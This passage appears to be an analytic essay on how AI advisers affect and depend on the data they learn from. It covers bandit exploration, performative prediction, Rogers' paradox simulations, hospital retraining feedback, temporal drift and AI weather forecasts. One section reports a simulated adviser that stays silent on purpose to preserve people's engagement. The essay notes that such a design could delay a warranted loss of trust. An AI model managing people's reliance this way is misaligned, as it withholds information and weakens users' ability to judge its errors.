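In their essay for Skeptic, Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger write that data-driven machine learning "does not experiment". This is true of models fitted to existing records, as most diagnostic and forecasting programs are, but not of the bandit strategies that Wei and Srivastava studied, which choose options partly because their results are uncertain. Reinforcement learning programs also experiment. They learn by acting and receiving rewards, so they have to try actions whose value they don't yet know.

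A company can also run experiments itself when its model does not. Websites routinely show two versions of a page or a recommendation to random groups of users and keep the one that does better. Retraining on the results gives an ordinary model the varied records that premise 3 requires. However, these tests usually measure quick results, such as clicks or purchases, so a company could run them for years without learning whether the recommendations left anyone better off.

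Waymo, the essay's own example, also experiments more than the essay suggests. The company has long supplemented its road data with simulations in which engineers alter a recorded scene and let the driving program find its own way through. In 2018, Waymo researchers reported that imitating recorded human driving had not been enough to train ChauffeurNet, an experimental driving program. They therefore altered the recorded paths to add simulated collisions and cars leaving the road to the training data, and trained the program to avoid both.

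Waymo evidently accepted the computing costs to which Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger object. Driving is well suited to simulation because engineers understand how cars move and a program can easily recognize a collision. A simulator can vary the car's own choices, but it includes only the human behaviour that its designers have built into it. If pedestrians start stepping in front of driverless cars because they've learned that the cars will stop, the simulator won't include this change until someone has observed it on real streets.

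### Options that improve only with use

The early steam engine is a harder case for AI advisers than Waymo because it improved as a result of people building and using it. In the two-option example, B improved whether or not anyone chose it, so a few trials could reveal the change.

Now suppose that B starts at 50% and gains a tenth of a percentage point with each use until it reaches 80% after 300 uses. If everybody switched to B immediately, they would lose about five successes over the first 100 uses and gain from then on. But after 30 trials, B's average would be only about 51.5%, so an adviser applying the earlier test would almost certainly reject it.

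An adviser that makes this mistake and recommends A forever has no regret by the usual measure, because B stays worse than A as long as nobody uses it. Researchers who study "improving" or "rising" bandits, whose options get better with use, instead compare the learner's results with those of the best possible sequence of choices, including the later gains that early use would have made possible.

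Trying B in 2% of decisions, whatever the results, would eventually work here, because B would reach 300 uses after 15,000 decisions. By then, people who had switched to B at the start would have had nearly 3,000 more successes. The selective method that needed far fewer trials with 1,000 options would do worse, because it would abandon B after ten trials more than four times out of five. Efficient exploration quickly drops options that look bad, so it is poorly suited to an invention of this kind, which needs continued use despite poor early results.

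An adviser can give promising options time to improve and drop the rest if it has some knowledge of how options improve. Suppose B has reached 52%, has gained one point over the last 100 uses, and has 500 uses left. If returns diminish, meaning that each use adds no more than the one before, B cannot end above 57%, so the adviser can safely drop it. If B had gained five points over the last 100 uses, it could reach 77% and would be worth more trials. But when each outcome is either a success or a failure, two batches of 100 uses typically differ by about seven points by chance, so the adviser would have trouble detecting either trend. An engineer measuring the coal an engine burns per gallon of water pumped has a much clearer signal.

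Many inventions improve little for years and then a great deal after one key change, rather than showing diminishing returns. Suppose there are 100 inventions that all succeed 50% of the time for their first 300 uses, after which one of them jumps to 80%. Early results don't show which one will improve, so a learner has to try about half of them on average, which takes about 15,000 uses. The search sacrifices 1,500 successes, and the improved invention makes up that loss in about 7,500 decisions. The search is therefore worthwhile for a society with millions of decisions ahead of it, but not for a company with 5,000 customers left to serve.

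The same arithmetic applies to human tinkerers if they judge only by results. They can do better with foresight. An engineer who understands where an engine wastes heat, for example, can tell which design has room to improve. This is the best part of Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger's case, because records of finished engines may contain no such knowledge. But a program with a good physical model could use such knowledge too, and its developers could run several rival models to avoid the limits of one.

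The history also supports the essay's example less than it seems to. Thomas Newcomen's 1712 engine wasted most of its fuel, but it was mainly used at first to pump water out of coal mines, where fuel was cheap and the engine could already compete with horses. An adviser comparing energy efficiency would have rejected it, as the essay says, but one comparing the cost of pumping at each site might have recommended it to mine owners. The real danger may be to inventions without such a niche, especially if the people who fund tinkerers all consult the same adviser.

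### Forecasts that change the outcome

Advice can change the outcomes themselves as well as determine which ones enter the records. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes outside changes, such as an ageing population, from changes caused by using a model. For example, a forecast that a patient will return to hospital can lead to care that prevents the return.

People may also change to suit the model. *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes a loan applicant with $20,000 in savings and $40,000 in debt. The applicant learns that the lender's model penalizes debt more than it rewards savings, and uses all the savings to pay off half the debt. Chen and colleagues show that Ben-David's ceiling on error still applies if the population that responds to the model is treated as the new environment. Even a frozen adviser can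 therefore cause the change that makes it less accurate.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes this feedback mathematically, using a map from each possible model to the data that would result from using it. A model is *performatively stable* if it predicts at least as well as any other model on the data that results from its own use, so retraining on that data would not improve its predictions. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data that its own use would produce.

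Their simplest example is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With numbers chosen for illustration, suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each extra point of forecast adds a fifth of a point to the true chance. Retraining then goes as follows:

| Round | Forecast of heads | Actual heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | 74% |
| 3 | 74% | 74.8% |
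| 4 | 74.8% | 74.96% |

The process approaches a stable point at 75%, where forecast and outcome agree. Yet a forecast of 83% has a slightly lower average squared error (0.183 compared with 0.188), even though heads then come up only 77% of the time. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. "Optimal" in this theory means the smallest prediction error, which an adviser can achieve by making people more predictable without making them any better off.

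Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

ε measures how far the data move when the model changes by a given amount. The curvature γ measures how sharply the error grows as a model moves away from its best setting, and β measures how much the slope of the error changes when the data or the model change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the coin example this factor is a fifth, so the gap shrinks from 25 points to 5, then 1, then 0.2.

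The proof also requires the error to curve upwards everywhere and to change smoothly. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is always the opposite of what the model forecasts. A road might be jammed whenever the adviser says it will be clear, because everyone takes it, and clear whenever the adviser says it will be jammed. Retraining on the latest day then reverses the forecast every day. Neural networks rarely meet the curvature condition. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) relaxes it but sets a stricter limit on how the data may respond.

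Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between stable and optimal models is at most proportional to ε, so the two lie close together when the response to the model is weak. But this result also requires the curvature condition, which doesn't hold for an adviser that everyone obeys. In the two-option example, "always A" is stable even after B has risen to 80%, because the data contain no trials of B that could correct the adviser's old estimate. Retraining has converged, but people still lose an average of 0.2 successes per decision.

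### Later results on stability

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that predictions can be accurate without being useful. He studied forecasts that affect outcomes but not the facts the forecaster relies on. However people respond, a forecaster can efficiently find predictions that match the outcomes they produce, both overall and within many groups. Yet these predictions can have the largest error of any available when each is scored against the outcomes it would produce.

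For example, suppose pupils who hear that their chance of passing is above 50% all pass, those who hear a lower figure all fail, and those who hear exactly 50% pass half the time. Telling everyone 50% is accurate on average, and retraining would not change it. Yet it is the worst possible forecast, since telling everyone 100% would be right every time. Telling everyone 0% would also be right every time, but every pupil would fail. Neither of these last two forecasts has any prediction error, so someone has to tell the adviser that passing is the goal. Perdomo's framework allows this by scoring outcomes as well as accuracy.

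Two results from 2026 concern cases where people respond too strongly for ordinary retraining to converge. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable model to sufficient precision can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Nobody knows an efficient general method for finding one. The theorem concerns worst cases, but these include some with simple error measures and data that respond linearly.

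In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) get around this difficulty by having the adviser keep its past models and draw one at random for each person. If the learning method's average error approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, the mixture becomes stable however people respond. On the road where traffic always does the opposite of the forecast, retraining on the whole history instead of the latest day brings the forecast close to 50%, and the daily reversals stop. The result also covers several advisers that influence the same people, such as competing navigation apps.

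This randomness does not replace exploration. If every past model recommended A, the mixture will too. Farina and Perdomo also point out that stable solutions can have the highest error of all, and they leave open when stable solutions are also optimal.

Most of this work assumes that the environment changes only in response to the adviser. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) adds outside change by dividing the data into a part that responds to the model and a part that doesn't. If half the data don't respond, retraining can tolerate a response twice as strong in the other half. People who disregard the advice can therefore stabilize learning as well as add variety. But if the unresponsive part is itself changing, the stable model that retraining would settle on moves too. Lee and Zrnic proved that the total regret of retraining, relative to this moving target, is at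 most proportional to the initial gap between the model and the target plus the distance the target travels. Retraining can therefore follow slow drift but may do badly when conditions change abruptly. In their simulations with credit records, a larger unresponsive part reduced regret when that part stayed fixed and increased it when that part changed at random every round.

Lee and Zrnic also analysed a method that uses experiments to seek the optimal model instead of the stable one. The adviser makes a small random change to its model for half the population and the opposite change for the other half. After people have responded, it compares the errors and moves towards the better version. In principle, this is a counterexample to the claim that machine learning cannot experiment, but the method is guaranteed to find the best model only if small reductions in error always lead towards it.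 The steam engine did not meet this condition, because it had to spend a long time being worse than horses at most jobs before it became better.

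## Simulations of advisers and the people who follow them

The proofs about retraining take people's response to advice as given. A simulation can instead let people choose whether to rely on an adviser and change their minds depending on how well it serves them. Several of these simulations are based on an idea from a model of how people learn from each other.

### Why cheap copying may benefit nobody

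In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, the anthropologist Rogers (1988) imagined a species whose members have two ways to learn which behaviour suits their environment. An individual learner finds out directly, like a rat that tries an unknown food and is sometimes poisoned. A copier avoids the risks of trying things out by imitating a random member of the previous generation, but the behaviour it copies may be out of date.

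In the mathematical version, there are two behaviours, and the environment favours one of them. The right behaviour adds 1 to an individual's fitness and the wrong one subtracts 1. In each generation there is a probability u of a disturbance, after which either behaviour is equally likely to be right. Individual learners always find the right one but pay a cost c, so they gain 1 − c. A copied behaviour goes back to somebody who learned it directly one or more generations ago, and it is worth nothing on average if there has been a disturbance since then. If a share p of the population copies, a copier's average gain is

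(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u))

The table applies this formula to an invented case where learning costs 0.2 and the chance of a disturbance is 10%.

| Share who copy | Gain of a learner | Gain of a copier | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| One third | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 56% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Everybody | – | 0 | 0 |

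When copiers are rare, nearly everyone they imitate has just learned from the environment, so copiers get fresh information without having to learn it themselves. As copying spreads, they increasingly imitate other copiers, and their information gets older. Rogers assumed that whichever strategy does better becomes more common, so copying spreads until 56% of the population copies. At that point both strategies gain 0.80, the same as everyone would gain if nobody copied. This result is known as Rogers' paradox.

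Copying can raise the average gain in this model, but only temporarily. If only a third of people copied, the average would be 0.82, but copiers would do better than learners, so more people would copy until the surplus disappeared. A more stable world doesn't raise the average in the long run either. If the chance of a disturbance falls to 5%, the share who copy rises to 79%, and everyone still gains 0.80. *The Evolution of Social Learning Strategies* (2009) describes individual learners as producers of information and copiers as scroungers. The producers bear the whole burden of learning and get nothing back from the copiers.

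### An AI that learns from everyone

A language model trained on people's writing resembles someone who copies the whole population at once. Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, added such an AI to a simulation of 1,000 people. At each step, the environment has a 1% chance of changing, which makes a new behaviour the right one. People with the right behaviour, whom the paper calls "adapted", survive the step with probability 0.93, and the others with probability 0.85. New people replace the dead and inherit their way of learning from the survivors, apart from a 0.5% chance of switching to another.

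Learning for oneself succeeds 66% of the time, and a 5% cost reduces this to 0.95 × 0.66 = 0.627. If everybody learns this way, 62.7% of people become adapted and 93% of those survive, so the share who are both adapted and alive at the end of a step is

0.627 × 0.93 ≈ 0.58

Collins and colleagues then let people copy the AI without penalty. After each step, the AI updates to match the population, so its chance of being right equals the share of people who are adapted. Over 200,000 steps, the population settled at the same 0.58. Raising the penalty for copying other people, or making such copying less reliable, made the AI relatively more attractive but didn't change this result.

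However, the paper's equations do not fully explain the result. When someone copies a random person who has the right behaviour, they have at most a 99% chance of acquiring it, and then a 93% chance of surviving. Copiers therefore always score about 8% below the population average, so copying should never spread. This happens because the equations subtract the cost of learning from the learner's chance of success, and copiers inherit that lower chance. In Rogers' model, the cost reduces the learner's gain instead, so copiers avoid it. Collins and colleagues describe people switching between strategies in the simulation, so the program presumably includes something the equations omit. Rogers' version explains more clearly why the benefit of copying disappears.

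Either way, the population with an AI does as well in the long run as the one without, so the result does not show that AI makes people worse off.

### Which changes help

The most obvious remedy is to use the AI only when it is likely to do better than learning for oneself. Collins and colleagues simulated this by making the AI unavailable whenever it was less likely to succeed than individual learning. People relied on it much less, but the long-run share of adapted people stayed the same.

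Checking the AI's answer did help. In this variation, people consult the AI, find out whether its answer works, and learn for themselves if it doesn't. They fail only if both attempts fail, so their chance of success is

1 − (1 − AI's chance) × (1 − 0.627)

If everybody does this and survival stays at 0.93, the share of adapted people rises to about 0.89. The share is about 0.85 if the environment has a 10% chance of changing at each step, and 0.71 if the chance is 50%. In the simulations, checking also helped, but less when the environment changed quickly.

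The size of this benefit depends on the generous assumption that people can tell immediately, and without giving anything up, whether the answer worked. That is reasonable for a cook tasting a dish, but a patient who chose one of two cancer treatments may wait years and never learn how the other would have turned out. Collins and colleagues connect this strategy with the EU's AI Act, which requires that people overseeing certain systems be able to override them, but in the model this ability helps only because people know when to use it.

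Collins and colleagues also varied how often the AI updated in a population that checks the AI's answers. Updating more often helped only up to a point, which depended on how fast the environment changed. Updating too rarely lowered the share of adapted people, especially when change was fast.

A simplified calculation shows why there is such a point. If the AI updates with a small probability r at each step and the environment changes with a small probability u, the AI retains roughly r/(r + u) of what the population knows. It therefore retains about half if it updates as often as the environment changes, 91% if it updates ten times as often, and 99% if it updates a hundred times as often. Retraining more often than that adds cost and almost no accuracy, and no update schedule can make this AI better informed than the people it learns from.

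An AI can get past that limit if it learns from the environment directly, for example by running code to see whether it works. When the simulated AI could do this with few resources and usually succeeded, the population improved substantially, even if nobody checked its answers. When it used few resources but often reached wrong conclusions, the population did worse unless people checked. This bears on premise 5, that machine experiments cannot restore variety without using too many resources. In the simulation, a machine that experiments well removes the paradox because it produces new information instead of only passing on what others found.

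Finally, Collins and colleagues modeled AI use as weakening people's ability to learn for themselves. Each use multiplied a person's chance of learning successfully by 0.9, so seven uses cut it by more than half. In a population that checked the AI's answers, this lowered the share of adapted people below what checking alone had achieved. When people could also learn from each other at a higher cost, they gradually moved away from the AI and the share stayed high. The share also recovered when the simulated population began with only the AI and later phased it out. Collins and colleagues assumed the factor of 0.9 rather than measuring it, and people who stop using the AI may not always have someone nearby who still knows how to manage without it.

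### What produces the paradox

The paradox depends above all on the assumption that strategies spread according to how well they perform. People switch to copying while it works better than finding out for themselves and switch back when it works worse, which cancels any lasting gain. This switching also prevents the outcome that Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger fear. As the copied information gets worse, finding out for oneself becomes more attractive, so a population that switches in this way never reaches the last row of the table, where everyone copies and nobody knows anything current.

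Real people may not respond this way. They often can't compare the advice with what they would have learned alone, and they may use an adviser because it saves effort or because an employer requires it. If copying rises to 80% as a result, the average gain in the invented example falls to 0.67, below the 0.80 of a population without copying. If a public body paid enough people to keep learning directly, copying could stay near a third and everyone could share a lasting benefit. The paradox's prediction of no harm and no benefit therefore applies only to a population whose members notice payoffs and act on them.

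Other assumptions matter too. *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* confirms the paradox when each member of a population either always copies or always learns alone. Rogers also did not let individuals improve on what they copy, as scientists do when they start from published results. He concluded that if human culture is beneficial, something missing from his model must make it so. In *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence*, Wu, Dale and Hawkins (2024) treat the paradox as an example of what goes wrong when simulated agents are too simple, and note that many researchers responded by modifying the model.

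One modification adds a choice among several helpers. In *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), a program estimates from experience which person or AI system does best on each kind of task and assigns work accordingly. Bhatt and colleagues report that this resolves a variant of the paradox by narrowing down which learning strategies are worth trying. They also prove that such a program is useful only if the helpers differ in performance or cost, so it would add little if every AI had learned from the same population.

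### Models that learn from earlier models

Collins and colleagues left out AI systems trained on text that other AI systems wrote. Le (2026) includes them in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* and distinguishes two ways that copying can lose knowledge. It may drop a fact that is still true, or accurately preserve one that is no longer true.

In Le's model, new human writing supplies a given fact with probability φ. If it doesn't, the next model can still pick the fact up from the previous model's output, which works with probability σ, provided that the fact hasn't changed, which it does with probability u. Over many generations, the share of facts that the models have right settles at

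φ / (1 − (1 − φ)σ(1 − u))

Suppose new writing supplies a fifth of the facts each time. If copying is perfect and nothing changes, the models eventually get everything right. If each fact has a 5% chance of changing, they get 83% right. If nothing changes but copying succeeds only 90% of the time, they get 71% right. With both problems, they get 63% right.

Le tested the two kinds of loss on models. A simple program that predicts each word from the previous two was trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and each new version was then trained on the previous version's output. After twelve generations without new human text, 20% of the original coverage of rare words remained. With 10% human text in each generation, 49% remained, and with 30%, 75%. To study change, Le trained a small language model on 2,000 fictional facts, some of which changed between generations. The faster they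 changed, the more often the model gave outdated answers. The formula used measurements from the unchanging world and the known rate of change to predict the model's accuracy. For all but the most common facts, its predictions were within about 3 percentage points on average.

Models that started from the previous generation's learned parameters kept more facts when nothing changed, but also more outdated ones when facts did change. A developer who helps an adviser retain rare facts may therefore also make it slower to drop obsolete ones.

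In Le's last step, the people who write the human text can ask the AI model instead of finding things out themselves. As in Rogers' model, they turn to the AI model until both options benefit them equally, so its eventual reliability depends on how hard it is to find things out. This supports premise 3, that updating needs new data from the world, and gives an economic reason why people may supply less of that data than everyone would like.

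### When good advice damages the next model

In those simulations, advice goes out of date because the world changes, but in hospitals a model's predictions can undermine its successor by changing what happens to patients. *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022; final version in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2023) simulated this with records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston.

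Suppose a pattern in a patient's blood tests means a 40% risk of death, and a model's warning leads doctors to give extra care that halves the risk. In the new records, 20% of patients with this pattern die. A model retrained on these records will predict 20%, which is correct for patients who receive the extra care. But if doctors read 20% as a reason to withhold that care, the risk goes back to 40%.

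Vaid and colleagues simulated this process by changing recorded outcomes. In one version, 5% of the correct warnings of death led doctors to save the patient. They retrained the model on the altered records at regular intervals, each time setting its alarm threshold to catch 90% of deaths. They then measured specificity, the share of survivors for whom the model raises no alarm.

After one retraining, specificity was 27%, compared with 44% for a model trained on unaltered records. That means 730 false alarms instead of 560 for every 1,000 patients who survive. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity fell from 60% to 48% when 5% of correct warnings were effective, and to 41% when half were. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that the specificity loss in the published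 version ranged from 9% to 39% after one retraining. These are percentages of the original specificity, so the drop from 44% to 27% is a loss of 39%.

The simulation also assumed neglect, which may partly explain why so few effective warnings did so much damage. For 1% of the patients whom the model correctly expected to survive, Vaid and colleagues recorded a death instead, as if doctors had paid them too little attention. In an invented ward of 1,000 patients, 100 would die without the model. A model that catches 90 of those 100 and has a specificity of 44% would save four or five people if 5% of its correct warnings were effective, and neglect would kill about four. The additional deaths are among patients who looked safe, so a retrained model that must still catch 90% of deaths has to raise many more alarms. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining impairs a model even without neglect,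 but the figures above include neglect.

Some of the measured loss also comes from how the model's warnings are scored. If the model warns about a patient and treatment then saves them, the warning counts as a false alarm because the patient survived. The simulation also doesn't compare the model's advice with what doctors would have decided alone.

In another scenario, Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that predicts kidney injury and then trained a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 followed kidney injuries, so preventing the injury could prevent the death. When they assumed that half of the correct kidney warnings were effective, 185 of these deaths disappeared from the records, and the new model's specificity was 54% instead of 63%. The new model's developers could have this problem even if they had never used the kidney model themselves.

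The last scenario involved no retraining. Two models made predictions for the same patients, and acting on one model's prediction could change a patient's condition enough to make the other's obsolete. When doctors acted on 10% of correct warnings, fewer than 1% of each model's 23,053 predictions became obsolete. When they acted on 75%, 25% of the kidney predictions and 30% of the mortality predictions did. A frozen adviser is just as vulnerable to this problem. Making new predictions after every change in treatment would largely prevent it, if the hospital can afford the tests.

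Repairing the training data is harder. Vaid and colleagues tried giving the model data on which patients had received care because of a prediction, and also tried removing those patients from the training data. Neither method fully restored performance, and removal discards many of the sickest patients, whose data are most useful for training the model.

In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, senior researcher Girish Nadkarni says that "we should not view predictive models as unreliable" but as tools that need regular maintenance. Vaid recommends that hospitals record which patients a prediction has affected.

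Retraining can also help. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a model trained on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested on the following six years. The model was scored on how well it distinguished patients who would be admitted from those who would not, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect. Its score averaged 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. Retraining every three months gave no further improvement. This is compatible with Vaid and colleagues' result if the predictions did not influence who was admitted, because the new records would then reflect changes in conditions but not effects of the model.

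The concern has since come up outside simulations. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes a Scottish tool whose developers faced it when they updated a model that family doctors could already see. In 2026, *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* argued that academic medicine still had no systematic science of retraining.

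### Advice withheld to keep people listening

An adviser can also lose its value because people stop paying attention to it. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, simulated an adviser that sometimes stays silent so that people keep listening. One of their examples is a car that warns of a collision every time its driver parks in the home garage, until the driver ignores all its warnings.

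In the model, a person makes a series of decisions in familiar or unfamiliar situations. Without advice, the person is always right in familiar situations and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. The advice is always correct, but the person follows it with a probability that Steyvers and Mayer call engagement. Each piece of unneeded advice reduces engagement by 30%, so after five in a row, someone who began by always following the advice follows it only 17% of the time. Engagement rises when advice prevents a mistake or when the person makes one.

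The adviser estimates the person's engagement from their successes and mistakes, because it can't observe engagement directly. It then looks several decisions ahead and compares the benefit of speaking now with the risk of losing the person's attention later. In one run of 100 decisions, people were right 91% of the time with this adviser, 85% with one that always spoke, and 77% without advice. The adviser achieved this by staying silent in familiar situations.

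Selective advice usually had a smaller advantage over constant advice than in that run. In a wider comparison with the same basic settings, people were right 86.6% of the time with selective advice, 83.6% with constant advice and 65.1% with no advice. When people were right in only 80% of familiar situations, the best strategy was to give advice every time. Even constant advice was therefore much better than none, though this result assumes that the adviser never makes a mistake.

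That assumption excludes the case where conditions change and the adviser is wrong. Losing faith in the adviser would then protect people, and an adviser designed to preserve engagement could delay that loss of faith. Staying silent in familiar situations is also risky, because a situation can look familiar after the right choice has changed. A driver who has taken the same road for years may not need advice until the day the road becomes slow. But selective silence lets people keep practising and gives the adviser records of unaided choices, although mostly in situations where people all choose alike. Steyvers and Mayer had not yet tested their assumptions about engagement on people.

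### From possible to common

A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible and which conditions it needs. Collins and colleagues' results, for example, show that an AI can be easy to use and learn from everyone without improving a population's knowledge. But the programmer chooses how the simulated people respond, so running the simulation more times can't show how common the mechanism is. That depends on facts such as how often people can tell that advice has failed and whether they then stop following it. For the hospital model, the crucial number is the share of warnings that change a patient's outcome. Vaid and colleagues tried values from 0% to 75%. To find out where it falls in that range, a hospital would need to record which warnings its doctors acted on and estimate what would have happened otherwise.

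## Models tested on later data and in a warmer climate

Researchers can measure how a frozen adviser's performance changes over time more easily than how people respond to it. They train a model on records from one period, stop all learning, and score it on records from a later period. For comparison, they also score it on records held back from the training period. This design directly tests premise 1, that a frozen adviser keeps the regularities it learned, and premise 2, that its advice gets worse when conditions change. Because nobody acts on the predictions, feedback can't distort the results, but the results also don't show how well people would have chosen alone.

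### How often frozen models get worse

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, applied this design to 32 datasets on the weather in Basel, waiting times at hospital clinics, flight delays at American airports, and share prices. They fitted four standard kinds of model, from linear regression to a neural network, to one year of records from each dataset. They repeated this with thousands of random starting dates so they could plot a model's error against the time since its training. They chose datasets without abrupt changes and models that predicted well when new.

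Of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, 91% got worse with age, but at different speeds. Some models' errors barely changed for several years, while others rose gradually. On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for about a year and then deteriorated suddenly, while a linear model trained on the same records stayed accurate. In other cases, the typical error stayed low but the gap between good and bad predictions widened. A user who checks only the typical error would miss this change. Vela and colleagues conclude that drift in the data cannot by itself explain when a model fails.

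The 91% is a share of combinations and doesn't measure how much harm the ageing would do. Some of the ageing may also come from the type of model. One of the four types, the random forest, predicts by averaging outcomes from its training records, so it can't forecast a share price above the highest one in those records, even if the price is rising steadily.

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, tested whether better training methods could prevent the decline. Their six tasks included predicting which hospital patients would die, sorting research papers by subject from their titles, and identifying a pupil's gender from a yearbook photo. In the yearbook task, they trained models on photos from before 1970 and tested them on later ones. Sometimes the relation between the input and the correct answer changed. For example, a title about attacks on neural networks used to indicate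 a paper on computer security, but later increasingly indicated one on machine learning.

Performance was on average 20% lower on the later data, and the average drop was the same when Yao and colleagues updated the models at every step and tested them only on the next few periods. They compared 13 training methods, including some designed to find patterns common to all periods and others designed to learn continually without forgetting. None did substantially better than plain training. Yao and colleagues included only datasets on which performance dropped substantially, so the 20% is not an estimate of how much a typical model declines.

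A lower score on later data can also mean that the later cases are harder for any model. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) separates the two explanations by dividing the old model's accuracy by that of a model trained on the later period. In an invented example, a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 72%, and a newly trained model reaches 80% on the same later cases, so the ratio is 0.9. Of the 18 points lost, eight are lost because the old model is out of date, and retraining would recover them. The other ten are lost because the later cases are harder, and retraining would not recover those.

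Later data can also be easier to predict. *Severe but Harmless* (2026) tested two large pretrained forecasting models, without further training, on nine combinations of dataset and type of change. In seven, the models did as well as before or better. The changes that looked most severe statistically were moves to off-peak hours, and both models improved on these. The paper compared each model's loss of accuracy with that of a simple forecast from historical averages, so a model that became less accurate did not count as failing if the simple forecast lost more. Advised choices can be compared with unaided ones in the same way.

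Two other papers suggest which models lose accuracy fastest over time. *Drift Happens* (2026) found that the features that most improve a model's accuracy in its training period are the first to stop working. Models that relied on a frozen, pretrained component were less accurate at first, but their accuracy declined more steadily. This resembles the trade-off between simple and complex rules described earlier. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that language models do best on text from years close to their training data, and that their performance drops more on later years than on earlier ones.

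Premise 2 therefore describes a common outcome, but the size of a change in the data is a poor guide to the damage.

### Forecasting in a warmer climate

Weather is a particularly useful test because the climate is changing and AI forecasts can be compared with those of physics-based models, which solve equations for how air, heat and moisture move. AI weather models learn from past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere a short time later, typically six hours, and repeat this step to forecast several days ahead. Most are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Once trained, they need a tiny fraction of the computing time that physics-based models need.

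Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, tested three AI models trained on weather since 1979: AIFS from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather. Each model made a ten-day forecast from every day of 1955, 2023 and a simulated 2049. The year 1955 was about 1.4°C colder than 2023 and stood in for the pre-industrial climate. The simulated 2049 was 2.9°C warmer than pre-industrial times.

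The typical temperature error was about the same for 2049 as for 2023. It was larger for 1955, but the forecasts were still useful. Rackow and colleagues infer that the processes that shape weather over a few days may not change much as the climate warms. If so, warming mostly changes the starting conditions the models receive, and a given state of the atmosphere still develops in much the same way.

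Even so, the forecasts drifted towards the climate of the training data. In forecasts for 2049, the global average temperature fell by 0.04 K a day in AIFS and by 0.07 K a day in Pangu-Weather. Pangu-Weather also cooled by 0.03 K a day in its forecasts for 2023, so the warmer climate seems to explain only a little over half of its drift. In forecasts for 1955, when the climate was colder, AIFS and GraphCast warmed by 0.3 K over ten days. GraphCast's global average for 2049 looked right only because it cooled too much over land and warmed too much over tropical oceans, and the two errors cancelled out.

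Some of the drift occurred because none of the three models takes sea ice as an input. In the simulated 2049, the Weddell Sea off Antarctica had lost much of its ice, but all three models cooled the air there towards temperatures typical of an icier sea. For a model without ice data, the relation between inputs and temperature had changed, since the same atmospheric readings now went with a different temperature. Rackow and colleagues suggest adding sea ice and soil moisture to the inputs.

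A drift of 0.4 K over ten days hardly matters for planning a weekend, but it would matter a great deal in a projection that runs for decades. The result for 2049 also has an unavoidable weakness. There are no observations from that year, so Rackow and colleagues had to score the forecasts against a physics-based simulation. The simulation came from a version of the same ECMWF model whose data had helped to train AIFS and GraphCast, which may have improved those two models' scores.

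### Storms stronger than any in the training data

An average over a whole year includes very few extreme events, so Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested an AI model called FourCastNet on storms stronger than any it had learned from. They trained one version on all weather from 1979 to 2015. For another, they removed the data from every time a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above was active anywhere, about a quarter of the total. For a third, they removed a quarter of the data at random but kept the strong storms, to check whether a smaller training set alone would make the forecasts worse. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

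One was Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 85 miles an hour within a day in 2023. The two versions trained on strong storms nearly always forecast that Lee would reach Category 5, though about a day late. The version trained without strong storms always forecast that Lee would weaken and then slowly recover to about Category 3. When Sun and colleagues started this version's forecasts from storms already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storms would weaken.

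Ordinary tests would not have revealed this failure. The version trained without strong storms did about as well as the others at predicting global weather, weaker cyclones, and even the paths of the strongest cyclones.

The results were better when Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from only one ocean region, either the North Atlantic or the Western Pacific. FourCastNet then forecast many Category 5 storms in that region, apparently using what it had learned from storms elsewhere. For three of the 13 test storms in the Western Pacific, it did about as well as the version trained on all the data. Every version was also trained on storms outside the tropics, which can have equally low air pressure, but those storms didn't help because a different physical process drives them. An event that is unprecedented in one place may therefore not be new to the model if something physically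 similar has happened elsewhere.

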